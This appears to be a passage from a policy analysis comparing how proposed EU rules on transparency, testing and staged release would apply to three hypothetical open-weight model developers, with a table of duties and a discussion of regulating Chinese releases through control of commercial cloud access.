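Suppose three developers are each about to publish a model. A university has trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and will publish the weights, data and code. A company has trained one with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It will publish the weights under Apache 2.0 with a short description, and sell hosted access. A third developer has trained one with 100 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and it is nearly as capable as the best closed models. The table shows how the choices above apply to each developer.

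| | University's small fully open model | Company's mid-size open-weight model | Open-weight model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency would lift | Nearly all documentation, and the official training summary if the university lists its sources | Documents on architecture and integration | Documents on architecture and integration |
| Research and innovation would lift | The representative, if the university is outside the EU, and any test fees | Nothing, because the company can afford the duties | Nothing |
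| Loss of control would lift | Recalling or monitoring other people's copies | Recalling or monitoring other people's copies | Recalling or monitoring other people's copies |
| Duties that remain | Copyright policy, contact person, short record of compute and tests, quick screening test | Records of training, data and evaluations; copyright policy and training summary; representative if foreign; screening, then tests on modified copies if it fails | All the company's duties, plus notice to the authority, outside tests on modified copies, staged release and incident reports |

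The university gains the most compared with current EU law, which would still require it to fill in the training summary. Its screening test might take a day. If the model showed a dangerous ability, the university would have to go through the fuller tests, because a small budget doesn't make a model safe.

The company would lose most of its present exemption. It would have to spend perhaps a month writing documents, at a cost of about 0.1% of its training budget. It might respond by publishing less, but it would still have its current reason to give away the weights, which is to attract customers for its hosted service.

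The third developer can't use the EU exemption today either, so the wait would be its main new burden in Europe. The change would be larger in the United States, because the reported framework would let it publish without any review.

If this developer is in Beijing, an American or European regulator can't make it delay a release. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI from an American think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems, so persuading one company wouldn't be enough. A ban on publication would fail against all of them unless China enforced something similar. Z.ai did, however, delay GLM-5.3 without any foreign order.

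A regulator can still control the model's commercial use in its own country. It could forbid cloud companies from offering any model near the frontier, wherever its developer is based, until a test report exists. If the developer refused to cooperate, government testers could download the weights and write the report themselves. Criminals could use the model in the meantime, but hospitals and banks would at least learn what it could do before building it into their systems. American and European developers would also face the same rule as their Chinese competitors in the market where most of their customers are.
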